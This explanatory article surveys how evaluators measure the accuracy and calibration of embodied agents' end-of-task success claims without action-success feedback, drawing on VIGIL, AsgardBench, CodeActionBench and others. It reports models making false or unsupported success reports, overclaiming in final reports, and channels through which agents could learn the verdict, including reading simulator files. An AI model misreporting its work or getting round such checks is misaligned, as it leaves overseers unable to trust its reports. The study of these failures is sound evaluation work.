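# Measuring the calibration of success claims by embodied agents that get no action-success feedback

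## What a success claim is and when it is calibrated

An embodied agent perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space through a body or a camera. Examples include household robots and language models that steer a virtual body through a simulated kitchen. A success claim is the agent's statement, at the end of a task, that it accomplished the task. People who rely on the agent want to know how often these claims are true. If the agent also attaches a probability to each claim, the claims are calibrated when the probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Accuracy and calibration matter most when the environment gives the agent no feedback on whether its actions worked, because the agent then has to judge the outcome from what it can see.

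### One refrigerator

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to approach a refrigerator in a simulated house and open it. The task is part of VIGIL, the paper's evaluation framework. The refrigerator is in view at the start, and the agent has 25 steps. At each step it receives a single colour image from its own viewpoint, then either moves, tilts the camera, acts on the object at a chosen pixel, or submits a report. Each full run is called an episode.

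The agent works under partial observation, which means its camera shows only part of the scene at any moment. The simulator, AI2-THOR, holds the rest. *Object state changes*, a documentation page by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), states that every object that can open has an openness value from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open) and a field that is true whenever that value is above 0. These values are part of the hidden state, the true state of the world, which the evaluator can read and the agent cannot. The verifier is the evaluator's program that uses the hidden state to decide whether the agent met the goal.

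An attempt to open the door can fail, for example because the door hits another object, in which case the simulator puts it back where it was, or because the agent stands too far away. According to AI2's *environment state*, AI2-THOR returns a true or false value after every action for whether it executed, and an error message gives the cause of a failure. This feedback is an action-success signal. VIGIL withholds it, so the agent gets only the next image. The agent ends the episode by submitting a final report, which consists of a status such as "success" or "fail" and a short justification, and the verifier compares the status with the hidden state. In the episode that Chen and colleagues show, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the refrigerator and reported success after the door had moved. The other models submitted reports that disagreed with the final state, some of them after failed attempts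 on the door.

Whether a claim counts as true depends on when the verifier checks the state. VIGIL's verifier judges this task by the state at the end of the episode. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning from video, counts an episode as successful if the goal condition held at any moment. An agent that opens the refrigerator and then knocks it shut therefore succeeds under SOLE-R1's rule but fails under VIGIL's. A report that the refrigerator *is* open needs a verifier that checks the final state.

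Verifiers also contain plain errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checks of three simulated manipulation benchmarks and confirmed 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects let an incomplete execution pass, and 21 rejected a valid one. One check accepted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above. Repairing the checks changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a robot policy's episodes. In a minority of episodes, therefore, a claim may disagree with the verifier because the verifier is wrong.

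### Doing, knowing, saying and stopping

To finish the refrigerator task properly, an agent must open the door, recognise that it is open, state that it is open, and stop acting. The agent can fail at any one of these steps and still get the others right. Saying that the agent "knows" the door is open means only that it has correctly judged the door to be open and that its observations justify the judgement.

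Suppose the refrigerator door hits a chair and swings shut. The agent looks at the closed door, reports failure and stops. VIGIL's matching rule accepts this report as correct, but the episode still counts as a failure because the refrigerator is closed.

Now suppose the refrigerator door does open, but the agent stands so close that a blank white panel fills the image before and after the attempt. If the agent reports success without stepping back to look, the report is correct and the episode ends on time, but the agent does not know it succeeded.

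An agent can recognise that the door is open but fail to report it correctly, by submitting the wrong status or one that the verifier cannot use. Something similar happened with RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robotics, on VIGIL tasks that ask only for the state of a visible object. The correct reports were "on", "off", "open" or "closed", but the model only ever answered "success" or "fail". It scored zero on these tasks, although their world-state condition held in 94.4% of episodes. Its reports don't show whether it had recognised the states.

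An agent can also open the door, note in its running commentary that the door is open, and then keep moving around the kitchen until its 25 steps run out without reporting success. This is a missing claim. InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 VIGIL episodes but submitted no report in 201 of those 399, mostly because it kept navigating. Chen and colleagues call this post-attainment drift. The behaviour alone does not show whether the model failed to recognise that the task was finished, or recognised it but did not report it.

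How well an evaluator can separate knowing, saying and stopping depends on the interface. In VIGIL, the agent can end an episode only by submitting its report, so reporting and stopping are the same act. Many earlier benchmarks provide a stop action with no report, so an agent that stops in front of the refrigerator may have judged it open or may have given up. An agent's behavior can still show that it knows something it doesn't say. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in language-model agents, includes scoring rules for how an agent responds when an action changes nothing. An agent gets full marks for acknowledging the failure and adapting, partial marks for adapting without mentioning it, and zero for carrying on as if the action had worked. An agent that silently steps closer to the refrigerator and tries again would get partial marks.

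### When a claim is calibrated

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) gives the example that a perfectly calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence. In the refrigerator example, an agent is calibrated if the door is open in 80% of the episodes where it gives an open door a probability of 80%, and likewise at every other level it uses. To check this, an evaluator groups the claims by stated confidence and computes the mean confidence and the share of true claims in each group. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the plot of these two values against each other as a calibration curve, or reliability diagram.

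An evaluator cannot sort yes-or-no claims by confidence. Suppose an agent attempts the refrigerator task in 100 episodes and claims success in 60, and the verifier confirms 45 of those claims. The evaluator can calculate only that the claims are 75% accurate. Plotting them as a single point, at 100% confidence and 75% accuracy, would require the evaluator to assume a certainty that the agent never stated. VIGIL's reports include no probabilities, so its results measure the accuracy of claims but not their calibration.

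An evaluator can get a probability from a model without asking for one, by repeating a question and counting how often each answer recurs. *Measuring short-form factuality* also did this, and compared how often an answer recurred with how often it was right. For an embodied agent, the evaluator would have to hold the episode fixed and repeat only the final question, because a second attempt at the task might end differently.

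Let the agent in the example now attach probabilities to its 60 claims.

| Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 60% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Mean: 75% | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The agent's mean probability equals the overall share of its claims that are true, so it has what *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls average calibration. It lacks strong calibration, which requires agreement at each probability level, because its probabilities are off by ten points in both groups. They are more extreme than its record warrants, which the paper treats as a sign of overconfidence. A user who acted only on the 90% claims would find the refrigerator closed twice as often as expected.

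An agent that attached 75% confidence to each of the 60 claims would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help that user find the 15 refrigerators that are still shut. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a model can cheat this notion of calibration, and giving a constant answer at the right level is one way to do so. A constant answer lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

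Calibration is a property of a set of claims. A single report that a door has an 80% chance of being open is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whether or not the door is open. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) treats calibration as a statement about frequencies within a specified reference class, and shows that predictions can match frequencies over a whole run without matching them within subsets of it. An agent could be calibrated over household tasks in general and badly overconfident about refrigerators. Missing claims also shrink the reference class. InternVL3.5-38B submitted a report in only 28.3% of its VIGIL episodes, so even if those reports had carried probabilities, a calibration curve would have left out more than 700 of the 1,000 episodes.

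### False, unsupported and dishonest claims

A tally of true claims does not reveal whether the agent had any reason to make them. A success claim is false when the task in fact failed. It is unsupported when the agent's own observations did not justify it, whether or not it happens to be true. It is a lie only if the agent judged otherwise than it stated. These properties combine more freely than everyday speech suggests, as the claim "the refrigerator is open" shows:

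| What the camera showed | What the agent judged | The door | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door swinging open | Open | Open | True and supported |
| A blank panel throughout | Open | Open | True and unsupported: a lucky guess |
| A blank panel throughout | Open | Closed | False and unsupported |
| An open door, which then swung shut out of view | Open | Closed | False, though the agent had grounds for it |
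| A closed door | Closed | Closed | False and a lie |

An evaluator can use the hidden state to check whether a success claim is true, and the images the agent received to check whether the claim was supported. Neither record contains the agent's judgement, so showing that the agent lied takes further evidence. Chen and colleagues found many false success reports from episodes in which the agent had made no progress. They offer two explanations that their data cannot separate: the model misjudged the state, or it used the report as a default way to end the episode. A misjudgement is an honest error, and a default exit may involve no judgement for the report to contradict.

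VIGIL calls a report unsupported when the hidden state contradicts it, so the word there means nearly the same as "false". Here, support comes from the agent's observations, so a lucky guess counts against the agent even though VIGIL's verifier would pass it.

An agent's stated justification for a claim is weak evidence that the claim is supported. In another VIGIL episode, the agent had to state whether a microwave in plain view was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that it was closed. Doubao Seed 1.8, a ByteDance model, reported that it was open and gave as its reason that it had observed the door to be open, which the image contradicts. A false claim can also have real support when appearances mislead. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) gives the example of a peg that looks seated in its socket but is not.

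### Why the missing signal matters

Chen and colleagues withhold the simulator's success signal from agents in VIGIL because an agent that received it could report success correctly just by repeating it. If the agent were told that its attempt on the refrigerator had succeeded, for example, it could report success with its camera switched off. Such a report would be evidence that the signal works, but not evidence about the agent's own judgement.

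On longer tasks, a success claim that only echoes the action-success signal would be unreliable, because the signal covers one action and the goal may depend on many. In *RobotWorld*, a benchmark of 84 simulated robot tasks, some agents brought the robot to the commanded pose but lost the object on the way (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's evaluator does not accept a completed command or the agent's own statement as proof of success. An agent that gets feedback only about motion, such as a message that something blocked the path, has even more to judge for itself.

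Physical robots often have no action-success signal to withhold. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), the simulator supplied success detection, but the researchers had to build it for the real robot. For tasks such as hanging an object on a hook, they checked the colour of selected pixels at the hook and required the gripper to have been open for five steps. They describe success detection as a potential bottleneck for realistic tasks such as folding a sock, and say it can push designers towards constrained tasks whose outcome is easy to detect.

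Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a Google product announcement, count knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, list obstacles that include objects hiding one another, poor light, ambiguous instructions, and the need to combine several camera views. A robot decides whether to try again or move on by judging whether a step succeeded, so an error makes it repeat finished work or build on a failed step.

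A robot that does have a success check may have only a simple one. Bedi simulated a robot that flags its own successes from joint data alone and compared the flags with the true outcomes. In a cube-transfer task, 238 of 500 flagged episodes were failures, and in a peg-insertion task, 159 of 500 were. Bedi disturbed the objects to provoke failures and tested only two tasks with a scripted controller, so the results show that such flags can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong in working robots.

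Removing success feedback can also lower the number of tasks an agent completes, because an agent that misjudges the outcome stops too early or carries on too long. In *Inhabitant* (2026), a framework in which a language-model agent plans human movement through a scene, the agent normally learns after every try whether it has solved the task. Without that check, success fell from 95% to 85% when the agent still received numerical measurements of the scene, and from 85% to 70% when it had only rendered images. The comparison appears to rest on 20 tasks, so these drops would be two and three tasks. On the full set of 75 tasks, also without the check, nine out of ten episodes that the agent chose to end were successes.

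## Choosing what the agent may observe

After every action, the evaluator decides what the agent learns about the result. The more directly this information indicates whether the task succeeded, the less a correct success claim reveals about the agent's own judgement.

### Four levels of feedback

Suppose an agent tries to switch on a lamp. The evaluator can choose among four levels of feedback, from least to most:

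| Level | What the agent receives after the attempt | What a correct success claim shows |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | The next camera image | The agent judged the outcome by sight, or guessed |
| Images plus execution feedback | The image and, for example, a message that the lamp was out of reach | The agent judged the outcome from sight and from information about its movements, or guessed |
| Action-success signal | The image and the word "success" or "failure" for that attempt | The agent kept track of which steps the task needs and which of them worked |
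| Goal message | The image and a notice that the task is complete | The agent can pass on a message |

This order does not depend on how much data the agent receives. A robot with execution feedback may receive dozens of readings per action, while an action-success signal can be a single word.

Execution feedback can show that an attempt failed, but the absence of an error message is only weak evidence that it succeeded. For example, an agent that gets a message that a lamp is out of reach knows it failed to switch the lamp on. Without that message, the agent still has to look at the lamp, because it may have been within reach and missed the switch. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed and 15 of the 60 failures trigger the message, only 40 of the 85 attempts without a message (47%) are successes.

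An agent with an action-success signal can still forget a step, misunderstand the goal, or overlook that a later action undid an earlier one, so tests with this signal measure how well the agent tracks its progress more than how well it perceives the scene. Telling the agent whether it has met the goal leaves it nothing to judge, but is useful as a control. An agent that is told this and still reports wrongly has a problem with reporting or stopping, regardless of how well it perceives the scene.

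### Where existing benchmarks stand

In VIGIL, the framework from the refrigerator example, Chen and colleagues show the agent only the current image, without depth, position or earlier images. Its only memory is a text record of up to 20 turns, which includes any notes it wrote. If the agent sees a lamp light up and then turns away, it has no record of the light unless it wrote that down. The longest tasks allow 40 steps, so the record can lose the first half of an episode before the agent reports. An evaluator checking whether a claim had support must therefore decide whether to count everything the agent saw or only what it still had when it reported. If only the lost part of the record contradicts a false claim, the error suggests limited memory rather than poor vision.

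*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent execution feedback but never the verifier's verdict. It has 25 manipulation tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack, in which the agent controls a simulated two-armed robot through tool calls or Python programs. The agent can take pictures with a head camera and two wrist cameras. It can also read the arm positions, the gripper opening, any contact on the fingers, and how far each movement got. The contact reading identifies the finger but not the object, so a gripper that closed on the wrong thing can produce much the same reading as one that grasped the mug.

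*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), a set of 108 household tasks, gives the agent an action-success signal at every step. The agent chooses actions such as "PICKUP Mug", and the simulator handles walking and grasping. The agent then receives images from before and after the action, along with a history that marks each past action as a success or a failure. The prompt instructs the agent to treat these marks as ground truth, even where the images might suggest otherwise.

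Tupini and colleagues also ran their tasks without the marks, and with explanations of each failure. Without the marks, five of the six models tested this way completed fewer tasks. The median success rate of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, fell from 68.8% to 55.2%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. With explanations, GPT-4o's rate was 41.2%, higher than with the marks alone, while Kimi-K2.5's was slightly lower, at 66.4%. Each task accounts for about 0.9 percentage points, so the smaller differences amount to two or three tasks. The rates measure task completion, not the accuracy of success claims, which the agents had no way to make.

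EmbodiedBench (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,128 high-level and low-level tasks in four simulated environments. In its household tasks, which are based on the ALFRED dataset, the agent receives text stating whether an action was valid and possible reasons why it failed. In the navigation tasks, the text covers events such as collisions. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the ALFRED-based tasks with images and 58.0% without them, so the text supplied most of the information the images would have. Success claims from such tasks would provide little evidence of whether the model can see what it has done. In the low-level tasks, however, removing images reduced performance by 40% to 70%.

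Chen and colleagues record that the agent in NativeEmbodied, a 2026 benchmark with 1,085 tasks, gets some outside confirmation of progress, action success or completion. Their label doesn't distinguish among these three, so it places NativeEmbodied above the images-only level but not at a specific level. They give the same label to the other nine earlier benchmarks in their comparison.

The benchmarks also differ in how much visual history they keep and in what ends an episode:

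| Benchmark | Images available to the agent | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | The current one | The agent's report, or a limit |
| CodeActionBench | Recent ones, and older ones on request | The agent's "done" call, a limit, or an error |
| AsgardBench | The current one and the one before it | All goals met, or a limit |
| EmbodiedBench | Mainly the current one | Task success or the step limit, by its formal definition |

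EmbodiedBench's entry on endings needs checking against its code, because Chen and colleagues list it as having a stop action. CodeActionBench's entry on images describes the paper's own harness, the program that passes messages between the model and the robot, which lets the model see images from the two latest rounds of observation. Two other configurations use Codex CLI and Claude Code, coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic that manage images in their own way. Agents with the same robot interface can therefore have different evidence when they judge the outcome.

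### The limit that observation sets

Even a perfect observer can be wrong if the images are ambiguous. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an error, based on how often attempts succeed, how often a given image follows a success, and how often it follows a failure.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts to switch on a lamp. The lamp looks lit after 90% of the successes and after 20% of the failures, perhaps because sunlight falls on the shade. The probability of success, given that the lamp looks lit, is:

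P(success | looks lit) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

In 100 attempts, the lamp looks lit after 36 successes and 12 failures. An agent that claims success whenever the lamp looks lit therefore makes 48 claims, of which 12 are false. If the images hold no other clue, closer attention would not remove those 12 errors. The lamp looks dark in the other 52 attempts, of which 4 are successes, so the probability of success falls to about 8%. An agent that states 75% when the lamp looks lit and 8% when it looks dark is perfectly calibrated and uses all the information in the images.

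Now suppose the task is to put a spoon in a drawer and close it. The agent again succeeds in 40% of its attempts, but its images look the same whether or not the spoon is inside. Call the probability of that view *p*. It has the same value after a success and after a failure, so it cancels out:

P(success | closed drawer) = (p × 0.4) / (p × 0.4 + p × 0.6) = 40%

No agent can do better than report a 40% chance of success. If it must answer yes or no, its best policy is to report failure every time, which is right in 60% of episodes. An agent with no record of how often it succeeds at such tasks cannot work out the 40% figure, so an evaluator who expects calibrated answers here should consider supplying that record.

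The calculation has to include everything the agent observed, as well as its own actions. An earlier image of the spoon landing in the drawer would raise the probability well above 40%. In some VIGIL tasks, the agent only has to click on a named object. The click changes nothing in the scene, so the next image is the same whether it hit or missed. The agent can still judge the result, because it chose the pixel and can see what is there.

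Hidden thresholds limit the agent in a similar way. VIGIL's approach tasks require the agent to stop less than 1.5 m from the target, and an image taken at 1.4 m looks much like one taken at 1.6 m. Lyu and colleagues ask the robot to open a microwave door "wide", and their verifier requires 60% of the door's range. A robot that opens it to 55% and claims success may have seen the door correctly and misjudged only the threshold. Stating the threshold in the instruction would remove that source of error, although the agent would still have to estimate the angle.

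In the lamp example, the 20% could be due to the image or to the observer. Tupini and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4o reported that a pan was on fire when the image contained only reflections. Another observer might have read the same image correctly, and an error is due to the image only if no observer could avoid it.

### Checking whether the outcome can be read

An evaluator can estimate this limit by giving the agent's images to people, or to a model that sees better than the agent:

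1. Take a sample of finished episodes that includes both successes and failures.
2. Give each observer what the agent received, in order, with its actions and any feedback but without its final report.
3. Ask whether the task succeeded, allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and ask which image settles it.
4. Compare the answers with the hidden state.

An episode is readable if the observers agree, are right, and point to an image that shows the outcome. It is unreadable if they cannot tell the outcome, or if they disagree and neither side has good grounds. It is misleading if they agree but are wrong, for example because a lamp looks lit when it is off. Asking for the image guards against lucky guesses, since three observers who guess by tossing coins will all be right in one episode out of eight.

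With these marks, the evaluator can score readable and unreadable episodes separately. A false claim on a readable episode is the agent's error. On an unreadable episode, the evaluator can test whether the agent reports its uncertainty, but scoring claims only as right or wrong would mostly reward lucky guesses.

A person may miss a change of a few pixels, and a strong model may share the agent's blind spots, so the images may show an outcome even if neither can identify it. In a simulator, the evaluator can settle some cases by switching the object to the opposite state, rendering the same camera views again and comparing the pixels. If the images are identical, no observer could have used them to tell the two states apart.

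VIGIL applies a simple version of the check to tasks that ask the agent to report an object's state. The report counts only if the state is observable when the agent submits it. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from a closed microwave and then reported that it was closed. The report was correct, but the episode counted as a failure. VIGIL does not apply this condition to tasks that require the agent to change something.

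An agent may see an object clearly and still be unable to tell whether its action succeeded. Tupini and colleagues note that a toaster or microwave in AI2-THOR can look almost the same on and off. Sliced bread can look like a whole loaf, and even people sometimes cannot tell whether an object is in the agent's hand or on a counter. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers moved slices apart, removed the pepper shaker because it resembled the salt shaker, and kept cutlery out of deep sinks where the agent could not see it.

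They also drew a translucent hand over the image whenever the agent held something. Without it, all six models tested completed fewer tasks, and the completion rate of GLM-4.6V, another open-weight model, fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. But the simulator draws the hand only when a pickup has worked, so the image shows whether the pickup succeeded, which the test is meant to withhold. An evaluator can avoid this by showing a hand or gripper at all times.

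Benchmark designers more often check that a task can be done than that the agent can see whether it has succeeded. Lyu and colleagues wrote working solutions for all 25 of their tasks, using information about the scene that the agents never get. Tupini and colleagues kept a task only if a program with perfect knowledge of the scene could finish it. These checks rule out impossible tasks, but they don't ensure that an agent that finishes a task can see that it has done so.

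### Looking again

An agent that controls its own camera is partly responsible for the quality of its evidence. In the refrigerator example with the blank white panel, the agent's images do not show the outcome, but an image taken from one step back would show it.

In the lamp example, the first look raised the odds of success to 3 to 1. Suppose the lamp also looks lit from a second position, with the same error rates and with errors unrelated to those of the first view. The odds then rise by another factor of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. A second image from the same spot would add much less, because any sunlight that made the shade look lit in the first image would do the same in the second.

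An image from before the attempt can also help, since it lets the agent look for a change. When Tupini and colleagues removed the earlier image, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 68.8% to 64.8% and GLM-4.6V from 30.6% to 23.1%, but Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. These agents also received the success marks, so the comparison does not measure how much an earlier image helps an agent that must judge the outcome by sight.

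Each further observation can use up an agent's limited steps or time, and can disturb the scene. VIGIL's state-reporting tasks allow only five steps, and each camera movement uses one. To check a closed drawer, an agent has to open it and close it again, which may disturb the contents. CodeActionBench allows more observations, because its agents have between 28 and 98 tool calls and one program can take several pictures in a single call. A tool calculates how to point a wrist camera at a chosen spot, but moving the arm there uses simulated time and could knock something over.

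Agents with the same tools can gather different evidence. Lyu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra located points by comparing images from a moving wrist camera in all 75 of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, in the paper's own harness, did so in 10 attempts and felt for surfaces with the gripper in 71. Both methods serve mainly to find objects, but the difference shows that the interface limits what an agent may observe without determining what it does observe.

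The evaluator can test whether a further look would have helped by restoring the final state of an unreadable episode and letting a person inspect the scene using the agent's remaining steps. If the person can determine the outcome, the agent's claim of success was unsupported, because the agent skipped a check it could have made. If the person cannot determine the outcome either, the agent had good reason to be uncertain.

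### How success leaks in

A benchmark can withhold the success signal and still reveal the outcome through another channel. The reports then make the agent look more perceptive than it is.

**Error messages.** One AsgardBench explanation reads that a mug "must be in the SinkBasin to clean", which reveals that the mug is not in the sink. Such text can make up for missing images. Without images, Kimi-K2.5 completed 14.2% of tasks with no feedback, 21.9% with success marks and 41.4% with explanations. Qwen3-VL-235B did better with explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and plain success marks (32.4%). If every failed action produces an error, the absence of an error also reveals that an action worked.

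An evaluator can audit the messages by collecting all the text the agent receives and having a model predict each episode's outcome twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then from the actions plus the text. If the text improves the predictions, it carries information about success. Any execution feedback the evaluator has chosen to give will probably improve them, so the evaluator should list the permitted messages in advance and test the rest.

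A permitted message can still reveal whether the agent has succeeded at a particular task. One variant of VIGIL adds two kinds of execution feedback, including a warning when the agent tries to interact with something more than 1.5 m away. The approach tasks use the same distance as their success threshold. If the simulator measures both distances the same way, an agent could check whether it is close enough by trying to interact with the target and seeing whether the warning appears. Evaluators should therefore compare each message with the success condition of each task.

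The list of allowed actions can reveal whether an action succeeded. If "BreadSliced" appears among the available objects only after the agent has cut the bread, the agent can infer from the list that the cut worked. AsgardBench's sample prompt avoids this by listing sliced and whole foods together from the start. VIGIL avoids it by having agents act on pixels, with the same four skills throughout. Evaluators can check a benchmark for this leak by saving the list at every step and looking for changes that follow successful actions.

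Tools that answer questions about the scene need the same scrutiny. CodeActionBench lets an agent ask whether its arm can reach a given position. The motion planner ignores the table and the task objects, so its answer does not reveal where they are. If the planner accounted for the objects, an agent could locate them by asking about one position after another.

**Automatic endings.** AsgardBench stops a run as soon as all goals are met. An agent that knows this rule can infer that the task is unfinished whenever it is asked for another action, and that it has succeeded if it is asked for a report after an early stop. CodeActionBench is built on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator that records success once the goal condition holds. Lyu and colleagues let the agent continue after that point and score 21 of the 25 tasks by the final state. An evaluator can test for this leak by comparing how successful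 and failed episodes end. If the environment ends mainly the successful ones, it should let them continue until the agent stops or reaches a limit.

The timing of a request for a new plan can also reveal failure. In EmbodiedBench, an agent can plan several actions at once, and it plans again if one of them proves invalid. A request that comes before the old plan has run out therefore suggests that something went wrong. Requesting plans at fixed intervals would remove this clue.

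Step limits and response times can give an agent clues about whether its actions succeeded. AsgardBench sets a soft limit of 1.5 times the length of a known solution, with a minimum of 15 steps. Beyond it, an agent may continue only if it has recently used a new object or completed a new subgoal. An agent that knew this rule and counted its steps could infer progress from being allowed to continue. Response times can also be informative, because a simulator may respond sooner when it rejects a command than when it executes one. In CodeActionBench, simulated time did not advance during 1,262 of the 4,045 robot actions that did not complete. Agents in that benchmark are given the motion outcome, but in an images-only test, a visible clock could reveal that a command never started. Evaluators can hide the clock, return every response after the same delay, and check whether step limits or response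 times predict the outcome.

**Files and code.** An agent that can run programs might read the simulator's state or the verifier's result directly. Lyu and colleagues disabled Claude Code's built-in file, shell and web tools, and ran Codex CLI in a read-only sandbox without web search. An agent can still read files in a read-only sandbox, so the evaluator must also keep the simulator's files and saved verdicts outside it, and search the logs for attempts to open them.

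## Designing a final report that can be checked

After deciding what the agent may observe, the evaluator has to decide what the agent can report at the end and how a program will compare that report with the hidden state. The agent can express only the judgements that the report format allows, so a poor format can cause a correct judgement to be recorded as an error.

### Five forms of report

| Form | Example | What it shows | What it leaves out | How to check it |
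|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare stop | "Done" | The agent chose to end here | Whether it finished or gave up | Compare the state at the stop with the goal |
| Yes-or-no field | Success: yes | Whether the agent judges the goal met | Which state it thinks it sees, and how sure it is | Compare with the verifier's verdict |
| Named state | "Closed" | The condition the agent ascribes to the object | Whether it thinks the whole task is finished | Compare the word with the hidden state |
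| Free text | "I opened the door and checked it" | Reasons, doubts, partial progress | Anything the agent doesn't mention | A person or a model has to interpret it first |
| Probability | 80% | How sure the agent is | What its judgement rests on | Compare with outcomes over many episodes |

In navigation research, an agent's final report is often just a stop action. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) argued against ending an episode automatically when the agent gets close to its goal, because an agent can stumble upon a goal without understanding that it has arrived. It recommended giving the agent a "DONE" action and checking its position when it takes that action. A correct stop still proves little about what the agent saw. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) counts a stop as successful if the agent's pose is physically possible, the object is near enough,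 and the agent could see the object by looking around, even if it never looked.

Some evaluators allow several stops. In *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene* (2021), the agent could stop up to three times, and a correct stop ended the episode. Like other automatic endings, this reveals the outcome to the agent. Extra stops also make guessing more successful. If each guess has an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of three guesses will be right in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of episodes.

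A separate command for giving up turns the agent's decision to stop into a yes-or-no answer about whether it completed the task. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 robot manipulation tasks, lets the agent either declare completion or give up, and withholds the verdict in both cases.

A final report that names the resulting state is more specific than one that only answers "yes" to whether the task succeeded. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a sitting task in which agents running on Gemini 4 and DeepSeek issued a "sit" command, declared themselves seated and stopped. Both failed the hidden check. Because the agents reported "seated" rather than "success", an evaluator can identify which fact they got wrong. However, named states are easy to guess, since an agent that picks "open" or "closed" at random is right half the time.

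An agent writing a free-text report can leave out what it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied language-model agents without bodies and found that they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the final reports from these incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. A required yes-or-no field would have forced the agents to state whether the review was complete.

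Any of these forms can include a probability to express the agent's certainty, but the number can depend on how the evaluator words the question.

### How VIGIL obtains and checks a report

VIGIL's report combines a yes-or-no answer, a named state and a short text. An episode runs as follows:

1. The program loads one of 1,000 fixed episodes, each with an instruction, a starting position, a step limit and a hidden success condition.
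2. At every step, the agent uses one of four skills: navigate, look, interact with a pixel, or report. An interaction also names one of eight intents, such as opening, switching on or picking up.
3. To finish, the agent reports one of eight statuses, with its justification: "success", "fail", "unsafe", "invalid", "on", "off", "open" or "closed".
4. If the agent uses up its steps or makes too many malformed actions, the episode ends without a report. The program never submits one on the agent's behalf.
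5. A fixed rule compares the status with the hidden state. It ignores the justification.

Chen and colleagues divide the episodes equally among eight families of tasks. Four test a single ability, and four combine several:

| Family | What the agent must do | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Click on a named object in view | 5 |
| Distance approach | Move to within 1.5 m of an object in view | 12 |
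| View search | Find an object that is out of view at the start | 20 |
| State verification | Report whether an object is on or off, open or closed | 5 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and act on it once | 25 |
| Search and interact | Find an object, go to it and act on it | 35 |
| Sequential manipulation | Carry out steps in order, such as opening a container and taking something out | 30 |
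| Constraint resolving | Clear an obstacle, then act on the object behind it | 40 |

The matching rule has one mode for state verification and another for the seven families with a goal:

- **Goal tasks:** the report matches if the status is "success" and the agent met the goal, or if the status is "fail", "unsafe" or "invalid" and it did not.
- **State questions:** the report matches only if the status is exactly the expected word.

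The program needs no judge to interpret the report, so it always gives the same result for the same status and state. But VIGIL converts any unknown status to "invalid", which counts as a negative report, so on a failed goal task, an agent that submits a nonsense word is counted as matching the outcome, just like one that honestly reports failure. An evaluator can avoid this by recording unknown statuses separately.

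### The "done" call in CodeActionBench

CodeActionBench, the set of 25 two-armed manipulation tasks, uses a simpler report. The agent calls "done" when it judges the task complete or decides that it can't proceed. The call ends the attempt and includes a free-text account and a true-or-false field for whether the agent claims success.

Lyu and colleagues compare the Boolean with the verifier's result and sort attempts into four groups: correct claims, overclaims, underclaims (failure reported on a successful attempt) and absent claims. Agents had little trouble supplying the Boolean, omitting it from only one of the 322 "done" calls in 675 attempts.

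The other 353 attempts ended without a "done" call, nearly all because the agent reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. A program counts as one tool call however many operations it contains, so agents that write programs use up their calls more slowly. The four configurations that relied most on programs hit the tool-call limit in 19 of 300 attempts, compared with 212 of 375 for the other five. The way an agent controls the robot therefore affects whether it gets to make a claim before the attempt ends.

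### Making an honest "fail" possible

An agent can admit failure only if the interface gives it a way to do so. VIGIL has a "fail" status, and CodeActionBench lets the agent set its success claim to false. Neither has an option for an agent that cannot tell whether it succeeded, such as one looking at a closed drawer that may contain the spoon. That agent has to guess or keep going until its steps run out.

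Admitting failure can mean several things. VIGIL defines "fail" as conceding that the agent cannot complete the task, so the label does not fit an agent that could finish with five more steps. *HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, separates these cases. After the planned steps, a review can accept the task as complete, identify an objective blockage, or set one further goal.

Scoring can also discourage an agent from honestly reporting failure. VIGIL's main score requires both a met goal and a matching report, so a failed episode scores zero whatever the agent reports. If an agent thinks it has a 10% chance of having succeeded, claiming success would earn it 0.1 points on average, and admitting failure would earn nothing. An agent that tried to maximise this score would therefore never admit failure.

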